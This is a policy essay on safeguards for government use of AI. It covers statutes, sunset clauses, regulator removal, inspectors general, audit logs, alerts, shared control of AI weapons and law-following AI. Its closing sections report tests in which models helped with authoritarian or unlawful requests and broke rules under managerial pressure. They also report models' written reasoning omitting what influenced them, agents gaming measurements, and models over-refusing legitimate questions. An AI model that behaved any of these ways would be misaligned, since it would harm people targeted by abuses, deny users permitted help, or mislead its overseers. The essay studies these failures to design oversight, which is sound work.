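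Voluntary rules work worst with the companies that most need supervision, since a reckless developer can decline to take part. They also constrain the government less than a statute would. The officials who invite developers to cooperate control large contracts and have shown they will exclude a supplier, so a company may feel unable to refuse a request that has no legal basis. Under the AI Act, a developer can ask a court to annul an unreasonable demand from the Commission, whereas the June order states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

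## Legal and institutional safeguards

The executive branch wrote many of the rules on the American government's own use of AI, so they are as easy to withdraw as the June order. There are older ways to make such limits last, and most have a track record outside AI.

### Statutes in place of directives

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the directive's central requirement, that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must approve certain weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need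 is urgent.

The department can update a directive quickly when weapons change, but the secretary can also weaken or cancel it without asking anyone outside the executive. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had told senators in May that he expected the policy to change more often than in the past (Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026)). The June memorandum also replaced an earlier one on AI and its guidance, according to Edwards's *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (2026). That guidance, from the Biden administration, had forbidden agencies to use AI to track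 people solely because they exercised constitutional rights. The new memorandum's ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law.

The directive governs a growing autonomous weapons effort. The administration asked for $55 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous weapons group, up from $225 million. In December the Pentagon set deadlines for establishing an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

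To escape a statute, a president has to persuade Congress to repeal it. The law on interrogation is a useful precedent. In 2009 Barack Obama issued an executive order limiting interrogators to the methods in an army manual, which any successor could revoke. Congress wrote the limit into law in 2015. Donald Trump promised in his 2016 campaign to bring back waterboarding, but as president he could not do so just by cancelling Obama's order. The statute was not the only restraint, since Trump also said he would defer to his defence secretary, James Mattis, who opposed torture.

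Statutes fail when nobody enforces them, as the War Powers Resolution shows, or when their terms are vague. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. If Congress left the term undefined, Pentagon lawyers would define it. Senator Elissa Slotkin told the May hearing that setting limits on the technology was part of Congress's job, and a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

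### Expiry dates and rising majorities

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, so the power's supporters have to win a vote to keep it, rather than its opponents having to win one to end it. This has sometimes worked. Section 215 of the Patriot Act expired on 1 June 2015 because senators could not agree on an extension, and the next day Congress passed the law that ended the bulk collection of telephone records. Congress let the expanded power under Section 215 lapse altogether in March 2020.

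A sunset clause is a much weaker safeguard when those who use the power also control its renewal, as the German and Hungarian governments did. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an American emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have kept one about Iran in force since 1979. Congress can end an emergency only by passing a law, which the president may veto. Trump vetoed such a measure in 2019, when Congress tried to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border.

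Bruce Ackerman, a legal scholar at Yale, proposed a stricter version in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The executive could act alone for a week or two after a terrorist attack, but the emergency would continue after that only if the legislature kept approving it by larger and larger majorities.

| Period | Share of members required | Votes in a 435-seat chamber |
|---|---|---|
| First two or three months | More than half | 218 |
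| Next two months | 60 percent | 261 |
| Next two months | 70 percent | 305 |
| Each later period of two months | 80 percent | 348 |

With their projected 258 seats in the next House of Representatives, the Democrats could start an emergency alone but would be three votes short at the first renewal. At the third renewal they would need votes from 90 of the other party's 177 members, so an emergency could last beyond its first half-year or so only if most of the opposition still supported it.

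South Africa's constitution has a milder form of this rule, requiring a simple majority for the first extension of an emergency and 60 percent for later ones. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government avoided this requirement by declaring a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which a minister could extend every month without a vote. The state of disaster lasted about two years. The choice was defensible because a state of disaster does not allow the government to suspend constitutional rights.

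A rising majority requirement also offers little protection if a smaller majority can abolish it. In 2010, Fidesz won 263 of the 386 seats in Hungary's parliament, which would have met the 60 percent requirement and fallen eight votes short of 70 percent, but was more than the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution. The final requirement of 80 percent may also be too strict for a real war. Ukraine's parliament has usually extended martial law with more than 300 votes out of 450 seats, but fewer than the 360 that an 80 percent rule would require. Ackerman designed his scheme for terrorism, not invasion, so a legislature that adopted it would have to define the difference.

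### Regulators after Trump v. Slaughter

For decades Congress protected some regulators by giving their heads fixed terms and letting the president dismiss them only for causes such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1935. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members without alleging any such cause, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. The Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three on 29 June 2026.

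In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts reasons that the FTC uses executive powers when it makes binding rules, enforces them and sues in the government's name, and that the people who use these powers must answer to the president because the Constitution gives the powers to him. Roberts quotes Madison, who told Congress in 1789 that officers should depend on the president and the president "on the community". The argument is democratic as well as legal, since voters cannot dismiss a commissioner whom the president has to keep. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replies in her dissent that the Constitution never mentions removal and that the ruling unsettles practice going back to 1887.

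Dozens of agencies have similar protections, and the president can probably now fire their members at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). That likely includes the commissioners who regulate nuclear safety. The Federal Reserve is an exception for now. On the same day, the court left one of its governors, Lisa Cook, in office. The Congressional Research Service reads that decision as upholding the Fed's protections. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) describes a narrower ruling that keeps Cook in her job during her lawsuit because the administration had not let her answer its accusations. On either reading, a new AI regulator that could write rules and punish companies would resemble the FTC more than the Fed.

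Lower courts are still deciding how broadly the Slaughter ruling applies. In November, appeal judges in Washington considered the dismissal of members of two little-known boards (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*). Another case concerns two immigration judges and could affect federal workers more widely, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*.

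Congress can still shape what an agency does. The Congressional Research Service suggests barring a commission from acting without a quorum, or requiring enough votes that at least one member of the minority party must agree. Either rule could restrain a president who wanted to use a regulator against his opponents, but not one who wanted to stop a watchdog from acting, because he can dismiss members until it lacks a quorum. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lost its quorum this way and cannot open investigations.

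### Inspectors general and auditors

An inspector general works inside a department, looks for waste and lawbreaking, and reports to both Congress and the department's head. Congress developed the idea after Watergate, according to The Washington Times (2025). Inspectors cannot order anyone to change what they are doing, so their influence depends on access to records and on others acting on their findings.

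A 2008 law required presidents to give Congress 30 days' written notice before dismissing an inspector general, and in 2022 Congress also required detailed, case-specific reasons. On 24 January 2025, his fifth day back in office, Trump dismissed 17 of them without providing either. AccessWDUN (2025) reports that the dismissals covered the inspectors general of all but two cabinet departments, and that the eight who later sued had each received the same two-sentence email about "changing priorities". The White House called the inspectors partisan.

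Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that Trump had obviously broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors general he had fired because he could give proper notice and remove them again 30 days later (Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025)). One plaintiff, Robert Storch, had been the Pentagon's inspector general and would have had authority to audit its use of AI. In July 2026, the plaintiffs were still preparing to argue about other remedies, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Trump also replaced the Education Department's acting inspector general, René Rocque, who had told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation.

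These laws gave Congress a right to notice and an explanation, but the courts did not enforce it against the president in time to matter. An auditor who works for the legislature is better protected. The head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. Forethought recommends expanding the GAO's capacity to audit national security AI. The trade-off is that the GAO can investigate and report but cannot enforce the law. It would also need the agencies that run classified systems to give it access.

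### Courts

A court can order a government to stop a practice only if someone entitled to sue brings a case. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by five votes to four, because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not prove that anyone had intercepted their messages. That June, Snowden's leak revealed an order for a Verizon company's telephone records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer of that company, so it could show that the government had its records, which it could not have done without the leak. Its lawsuit led to the 2015 ruling against bulk collection.

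People whom an agency has assessed with secret AI would face the same obstacle. Congress could require agencies to notify them once secrecy no longer served a purpose. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* also proposes public inventories of the AI that agencies use to make decisions. Under its proposals, an identifiable official would review life-altering decisions and record the reasons.

Someone can argue against the government even when a hearing has to be secret. Since 2015, the American surveillance court has been able to hear from outside lawyers with security clearances. In 2018 these lawyers persuaded the court that the FBI's search rules violated the statute, partly because staff did not record which searches concerned Americans. An appeals court largely agreed in 2019, and the FBI changed its rules. Without that change, nobody could have counted the searches concerning Americans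 later. But a judge decides which questions warrant an outside lawyer, and the court was still finding widespread violations in 2022.

Congress could require the Justice Department to publish the legal opinions that agencies rely on, with secret facts removed, within a set period such as 30 days. People outside the courtroom could then contest the legal theories in them. Some officials would respond by avoiding written advice, much as an Australian department left its lawyers' opinion on Robodebt in draft.

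Judges often know less than the officials they review. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) explains how administrative law handles this. Judges ask whether an agency considered all the evidence and gave its real reasons, and they leave the technical choice to the agency. In 2019 the Supreme Court used this approach to stop the first Trump administration from adding a citizenship question to the census, because the official explanation was contrived. An agency that could not reconstruct why its AI system reached a decision ought to fail the same test. But the test does not apply to the president's own orders, and judges tend to defer on military matters.

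### Technical staff for legislators

Legislators who get all their technical advice from the executive are poorly placed to question it. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to give members their own source of advice. In 1984 the office published a study by the physicist Ashton Carter, who doubted that weapons in space could provide the near-perfect missile defence President Reagan hoped for. Pentagon officials demanded that the office withdraw the study, but it had outside experts review the work and stood by it. The advice informed members, but Congress continued to fund the missile defence programme.

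A new Republican majority in Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, saving about $22 million a year. Critics of the office thought it was slow and said other bodies duplicated its work. Forethought wants Congress to revive it and to bring in more technical experts through fellowships. The experts' advice would have to reach ordinary members of both parties, whereas the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy kept its expertise to itself.

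### Protected disclosure

Courts and auditors often learn about wrongdoing from an insider. An American intelligence employee can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who judges whether it is credible. The agency's head must then send it to Congress within seven days.

In 2019 an intelligence officer used this procedure to report that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. Inspector General Michael Atkinson found the complaint credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress on the advice of Justice Department lawyers. The procedure succeeded because Atkinson insisted on telling Congress that the complaint existed, and the administration released it within weeks. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April, one of the dismissals that led Congress in 2022 to demand detailed reasons for such dismissals.

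Forethought proposes letting national security whistleblowers talk to Congress, so that no single official could block them. An employee who misunderstands a programme could expose legitimate secrets, but telling a few legislators with security clearances is less risky than telling a newspaper, which a frustrated employee may do next. Legal protection is also incomplete, because an agency can revoke an employee's security clearance and courts seldom review its reasons.

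Automation reduces the number of potential whistleblowers. If 200 analysts run a surveillance programme, any of them might object, but if AI does their work under the supervision of five engineers, only those five may know enough to complain.

### Whether law restrains governments at all

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at Chicago and Harvard, would expect most of these legal devices to fall short. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that the separation of powers no longer constrains American presidents much, because legislatures and judges act too slowly in crises, know less than the executive, and usually defer to it. In their view, politics restrains presidents instead, because presidents need votes, popularity, and enough credibility for others to cooperate with them.

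The Iran war fits this view fairly well, since Trump ignored a resolution that both chambers had passed and voters then punished his party. The Anthropic case fits less well, because a judge blocked the government-wide ban within four weeks. Political restraint also requires voters to know what is happening. They could not punish secret surveillance until somebody exposed it, and a ministry's treatment of benefits claimants rarely decides an election.

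In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg used data from many countries to test whether constitutional rights affect how governments behave. They compared the rights that constitutions had contained since 1946 with scores of government behaviour based on human rights reports. A government that already tolerates unions is more likely to write a right to unionise into its constitution, so a simple comparison would mislead. Chilton and Versteeg therefore used the rights in each constitution to estimate how inclined a country was to adopt others. They then compared countries that had a particular right with countries that were about equally likely to have it but did not.

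Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg found that governments respected rights that people exercise through organisations, such as forming unions and political parties, more when the constitution protected them. For individual rights, such as free speech, constitutional protection made no clear difference on average. They argue that a union or party has members, money and a reason to defend the right it depends on, while individuals struggle to act together. In their later book, *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), they add experiments and case studies, and conclude that even organisational rights can slow a determined government but usually don't stop it.

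Matching removes only the differences the researchers could estimate, so it could miss, for example, that a country adopted party rights because its politics were already about to open up. But the explanation fits the Australian welfare scheme, where most victims had debts too small to fight over before legal aid lawyers brought test cases. This suggests that a personal right to have an automated decision explained will achieve little unless unions, legal aid offices and privacy groups can enforce it.

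Chilton and Versteeg's finding is closer to Posner and Vermeule's view than it appears, because organisations defend rights partly by political means. The two pairs of scholars disagree about whether the law adds anything to politics. The South Korean case suggests that it can, because the constitution specified which vote would end martial law, so legislators, soldiers and citizens knew what to defend on the night it was declared.

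### Why the checks must be independent

If a court, a regulator, an auditor and an inspector general each failed to stop an abuse 20 percent of the time, and their failures were independent, all four would fail in 0.16 percent of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

Suppose one leader can dismiss all four guardians. Each still fails 20 percent of the time, but half of those failures happen because the leader has removed everyone at once. All four then fail together about 10 percent of the time, roughly 60 times as often as if they failed independently. If the leader's dismissals cause every failure, the figure rises to 20 percent and the last three guardians add no protection. A single outside check with the same failure rate would lower it to 4 percent.

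The figures are invented, but the email of January 2025 shows how such failures can coincide. Separating the offices is not enough either, because the same party may control both the legislature that hires the auditor and the presidency that runs the departments, a weakness Levinson and Pildes identified. Guardians are more independent when different people choose them at different times, and when at least one of them, such as a newspaper editor, does not owe the job to anyone in government.

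### What the checks cost

Adding independent checks makes it more likely that a sound policy will be blocked. If four bodies can each veto a policy, and each independently blocks 10 percent of sound ones, about 34 percent of sound policies will be blocked by at least one body. Every review also takes time. Forethought, which favours stronger rules on government AI, concedes that some of these rules could slow the government's adoption of AI, and that protecting a democracy matters only if it survives foreign competition.

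A check can also serve a party that has lost an election, as the checks held by Fidesz's appointees might have if Tisza had won fewer seats. At the last stage of Ackerman's scheme, any 88 members of a 435-seat chamber could end a state of emergency that the other 347 thought necessary, and they might demand an unrelated concession in return for voting to extend it.

Safeguards on government use of AI are burdensome mainly when they give someone a veto. An auditor's report or a whistleblower's complaint doesn't block a decision by itself, so a legislature can provide for many such checks on routine uses of AI. It has better reason to require prior consent for decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as using autonomous weapons against the country's own population.

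## Technical safeguards: records, shared control and AI that refuses unlawful orders

Laws on government AI work only if someone notices when officials break them. Engineers could build controls into government systems that make violations easier to notice, and some controls could prevent violations. Most of these controls are still proposals.

### What to log, and who keeps the log

Forethought wants agencies to log all their use of AI, and wants the law to treat the logs as federal records, which officials may not destroy without the National Archives' approval. Suppliers can seldom provide a record themselves, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. A tamper-resistant log could work like this:

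1. When an official gives an instruction, the system records the official's name, the time, the exact wording and the legal authority the official cites.
2. It records which version of the model ran, which databases it opened, what it produced and whether it refused.
3. It computes a digital fingerprint of each entry, a short code that also depends on the fingerprint before it. Anyone who altered an old entry would change every later fingerprint.
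4. The agency keeps the log and sends the latest fingerprint to a court every hour.
5. An auditor with a security clearance later reads the log, recomputes the fingerprints and compares them with the court's copies.

Fingerprints suit classified work because they reveal nothing useful about the log entries. They can prove that a record is missing, but they can't restore it. In 2005 the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations, and nobody faced charges for it. An outside body would therefore also need an encrypted copy of the full log, which it could open only with a judge's permission.

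The auditors also need their own computers. When Senate staff investigated the CIA's interrogations, they worked on a network at a CIA site. In 2014, the agency's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly searched the staff's files.

An automatic log would have shown that analysts were using filters to narrow Section 702 results to one American without the required record, but it would not reveal an agency's use of a second, unlogged system. Forethought argues that AI is easier to audit than officials are because it thinks "out loud". However, researchers have found that models' written reasoning sometimes omits what influenced the answer, so auditors should rely more on the record of what the system did.

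Courts also need to know about the system as a whole. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes a dossier on each AI system an agency uses in its decisions, covering the system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. He would also require a new public process when an update effectively changes the rule the system applies. Without this requirement, an agency could drift from its statute by installing an update. For example, a new version of a welfare model might reject 15 percent of claims instead of 10, even though the regulations had not changed.

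### Automatic alerts

Few people would read most of these logs, so Forethought proposes software that flags suspicious uses to an oversight body, such as the surveillance court or a committee of Congress. An alert could arrive within minutes, soon enough to matter even in a crisis as short as South Korea's.

False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose officials make a million requests a day, of which ten are unlawful, and the software catches 90 percent of the unlawful ones but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. The software would then send nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day, and a committee's staff would soon stop reading them. A second AI system could sort the alerts first. Congress could also limit alerts to a few serious events, such as an attempt to switch off the log or a search that names hundreds of people at a political meeting.

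Congress should decide for itself what triggers an alert, because an agency with that control could make the software less sensitive. Alerts to a committee should go to its senior members from both parties, since the president's allies may prefer to ignore them. Whoever receives an alert also needs some power to respond. A court can order an agency to stop, but a committee may have to rely on publicity or the next budget.

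### AI tools for legislators and judges

According to Caputo, American agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Legislators and judges could not examine that many systems by hand.

Caputo argues that AI could help judges examine agencies with less effort. He describes a recent revision of an air pollution standard that took three years to change one number, drew 700,000 public comments and came with a 200-page explanation. A model could find the assumptions behind the agency's conclusion and point a judge to the evidence for each. Judges could then question the substance of a decision instead of mostly checking that the agency had followed the right procedure.

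He also proposes that courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. This could save time, because one audit could cover thousands of decisions. But such an audit could have missed the main fault in Robodebt, because software can divide a year's income by 26 correctly and still apply an unlawful rule. Legislators and judges should avoid relying on the same model as the agency, since that model might repeat the agency's mistakes.

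### Sharing control of force

At least two officers must act together to launch an American nuclear missile. This guards against a rogue officer but not a rogue president, because the president alone can order a launch. Software could apply a stricter rule to AI weapons, such as keeping them locked until three of five designated people approve. This would restrain a president only if he could not replace those five people.

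Forethought also recommends that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup. Suppose an army has 10,000 armed drones and the software lets each commander control 200. A president who wanted to use them all would need 50 commanders to carry out the order, and any of them could refuse. The limit would have to be low and include drones that a commander controls through an AI assistant.

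Another option is geofencing, which stops a weapon from working in a particular area. An army could block its drones from firing inside the country unless several people approved. These controls create military risks, because an enemy could kill the people who give approval or fake the satellite signals that tell a drone where it is. Lawmakers could reasonably demand more approvals for using force against people at home than for shooting down an incoming missile.

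Buying from several suppliers would stop a hidden flaw or loyalty in one company's model from affecting the whole force. It would also make a supplier easier to replace. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* reports that Claude kept processing targets in the Iran war after the government-wide ban because the military had integrated it too deeply into classified systems to remove it. But each additional supplier needs its own security checks and gives hackers another company to attack.

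### AI that follows the law

Law-following AI would serve its user loyally but refuse to break the law, even to carry out a lawful order. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such systems with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for their user, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being searched.

O'Keefe and colleagues mainly argue that the threat of punishment restrains officials but not software. They imagine a prison warden who permanently damages a prisoner's eyesight by withholding his medicine. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute. But if an AI system runs the prison and deceives the staff into withholding the medicine, he may have nobody to sue, because the statute covers only persons and the state may be immune. They would therefore require agencies to show that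 a system follows the law before using it in sensitive roles. They also suggest that courts could cancel the decisions of systems that break the law.

The proposal leaves much of the design open:

- **Which laws count.** The core of constitutional and criminal law and basic rules on civil wrongs matter most. Requiring a system to obey every minor rule might make it useless.
- **How certain the system must be.** It could predict how a court would rule, without counting on bribing the judge, hiding evidence or getting a pardon. The paper accepts that a system may sometimes run a legal risk but does not fix how much. Prediction also works poorly for questions that courts seldom decide, such as whether a president may start a war.
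- **What happens after a refusal.** The system declines the task, and in hard cases it could consult human lawyers first. Whether it also reports the order is a separate choice. Reporting would stop an official from quietly trying another system, but it might also discourage officials from asking whether a plan is legal.

O'Keefe and colleagues would rather limit AI by law than by a company's ethical principles, because elected legislatures make law and courts can settle disputes about it.

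### Example: a list of protesters

Suppose an agency official orders an AI system to list everyone who attended a protest, using phone location data the agency bought from a data broker. The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights unless a statute authorises the records, the person consents, or the records are pertinent to an authorised law enforcement activity. Courts have not settled whether the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for purchased location data.

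Suppose also that the system proceeds if it estimates less than a 20 percent chance that a court would find the act illegal, and refuses if its estimate is above 60 percent. In between, it waits for a judge to rule. All the percentages here are invented.

| Situation | Chance of illegality | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The official only wants to know who protests | 90% | Refuses |
| Someone burned a car, and the official wants the phones that were beside it | 35% | Pauses |
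| The same request, after Congress has required a court order for purchased locations, but the official has none | 98% | Refuses |
| The official has a court order for the phones beside the car | 5% | Lists those phones |
| The official has that order but asks for every protester | 95% | Refuses |
| A new statute authorises lists of all protesters, and no court has reviewed it | 50% | Pauses |

Under the new requirement, the system refuses instead of pausing. A court order allows the search only for the phones it covers. In the last case, the system has to predict whether courts would strike down the statute under the First Amendment. If the Supreme Court upheld the statute, the system would compile the list.

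The thresholds matter as much as the law. If the designers let the system proceed below 40 percent instead of 20, it would list the phones beside the car without anyone's approval. Congress should set the thresholds in public rather than leave them to a supplier or an agency. The system would also need to keep a record of earlier requests, because an official could ask for the phones at the protest one day and for their owners' names the next.

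### What current models refuse

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that current models would not reliably refuse unlawful orders. *The Dictatorship Eval* measures whether models help with authoritarian requests, including ones that do not look authoritarian. Among 20 models, Claude Fable 5 refused 91 percent of the requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none, according to *The Alignment Tax*, a Live in the Future blog post about the results.

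In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), ChatGPT complied with 8 of 18 requests for disinformation or censorship (44.4 percent), the lowest rate of any category tested. When asked about suppressing protests, it said it could not help identify or profile dissidents, but then described how a government could combine camera footage, phone records and social media to find the organisers. A test that counted only stated refusals would have scored this answer as safe.

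*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 17 models from eight providers with claims from real influence campaigns linked to authoritarian states, and most models helped at least some of the time. *AuAu* (2026), which also tested 17 models, found that a simple authoritarian system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) greatly increased the models' authoritarian tendencies. Only two models resisted it. This finding is more worrying for government use, because a government that ran its own systems would write those instructions.

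Pressure at work can also weaken compliance. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested 12 models as company purchasing assistants and found that demands from managers led to many violations. Writing the rule into the system prompt was not enough to prevent them, and stating the penalty could make compliance worse by leading models to weigh the penalty against the benefits of breaking the law instead of treating the law as a duty. In *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), telling AI agents to obey copyright law greatly reduced violations, but people given the same instruction committed fewer violations than any model.

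None of these tests involved an AI agent taking orders inside a real government agency, and their percentages can't be compared because they used different requests. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that AI agents tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a measurement without meeting its purpose, so a system could pass a legal test without treating the law as binding.

### Who decides what is lawful

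Critics can object that law-following AI takes power from elected officials and judges. The president normally settles what the law means for the executive branch, usually through Justice Department lawyers. A system that rejected their reading would overrule officials who answer to voters. Its designers would also have to decide how it interprets statutes. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, ask whether such a system should follow a law's wording or its purpose, which judges disagree about.

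The best reply is that officials already swear to uphold the Constitution, and soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders. An official whose order an AI refused could also go to court. But one model's interpretation could apply across the whole government at once, as could one judge's mistaken ruling. *Law-Following AI* suggests sending disputes about these AI systems to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. The objection is strongest for close questions, where pausing is better than refusing, and weakest for an order to shut down the legislature.

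### Retraining or replacing the system

A government could also retrain a system that refuses, or buy a more obedient one. Claude's published constitution covers only general-access models, and *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* quotes Anthropic as saying that military models "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution." Forethought wants developers to write rules for government models, such as a ban on helping with a coup, and to test them on difficult cases. An executive order already requires the government's AI to be truth-seeking and politically neutral, and Forethought would put these requirements into statute.

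Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that removing some would require other people's cooperation and that others might discourage a leader from trying. A statute could require several officials to approve each new version of a military model and make the system report the change to Congress. A determined president might still get his way, but more people would know and have more time to object.

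### When the law itself has drifted

An AI system that follows the law would enforce bad laws as well as good ones. Under Hungary's 2025 assembly law, it might have helped the police identify people at Budapest Pride, unless it also took European law into account. Models already tend to defer to rules. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked 18 model configurations to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models refused 75.4 percent of the requests. They discussed the reasons against the rule in most cases, but often still declined to help.

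The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that ten commercial models were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise repressive leaders and governments. A model can therefore spread a repressive government's limits on speech without any official requesting it.

O'Keefe and colleagues allow for limits on AI beyond obedience to the law. Including constitutional law among the laws AI must follow would help where courts still enforce it. But if a ruling party has rewritten the constitution and chosen the judges, the AI's predictions of court rulings will favour that party. This is a reason to keep people in some posts that AI could fill, since a police officer can refuse to carry out a lawful order on grounds of conscience.

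### Refusal in war

People could die if a system wrongly refuses an order in combat. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), who work for a military AI company, tested 31 public models on questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. They found that safety training made models refuse many legitimate questions about violence, terrorism and military technology.

By contrast, the highest refusal rate reported in *ARMOR 2025* (2026) was 1.7 percent, or nine questions. The two tests used different questions, which may explain much of the gap. But even in *ARMOR 2025*, refusals were concentrated on serious matters, such as when soldiers may open fire and how they must treat detainees.

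Law-following AI might refuse fewer lawful orders than an ordinary chatbot, because the laws of war permit much of the violence that chatbots are trained to avoid discussing. But it could also miss violations that build up gradually. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that refusing openly illegal orders may not be enough, and tests models on sequences of decisions in a changing conflict. Before using such a system, an army would need to know how often the system refuses lawful orders and how often a series of orders that each look acceptable leads it to commit a crime.
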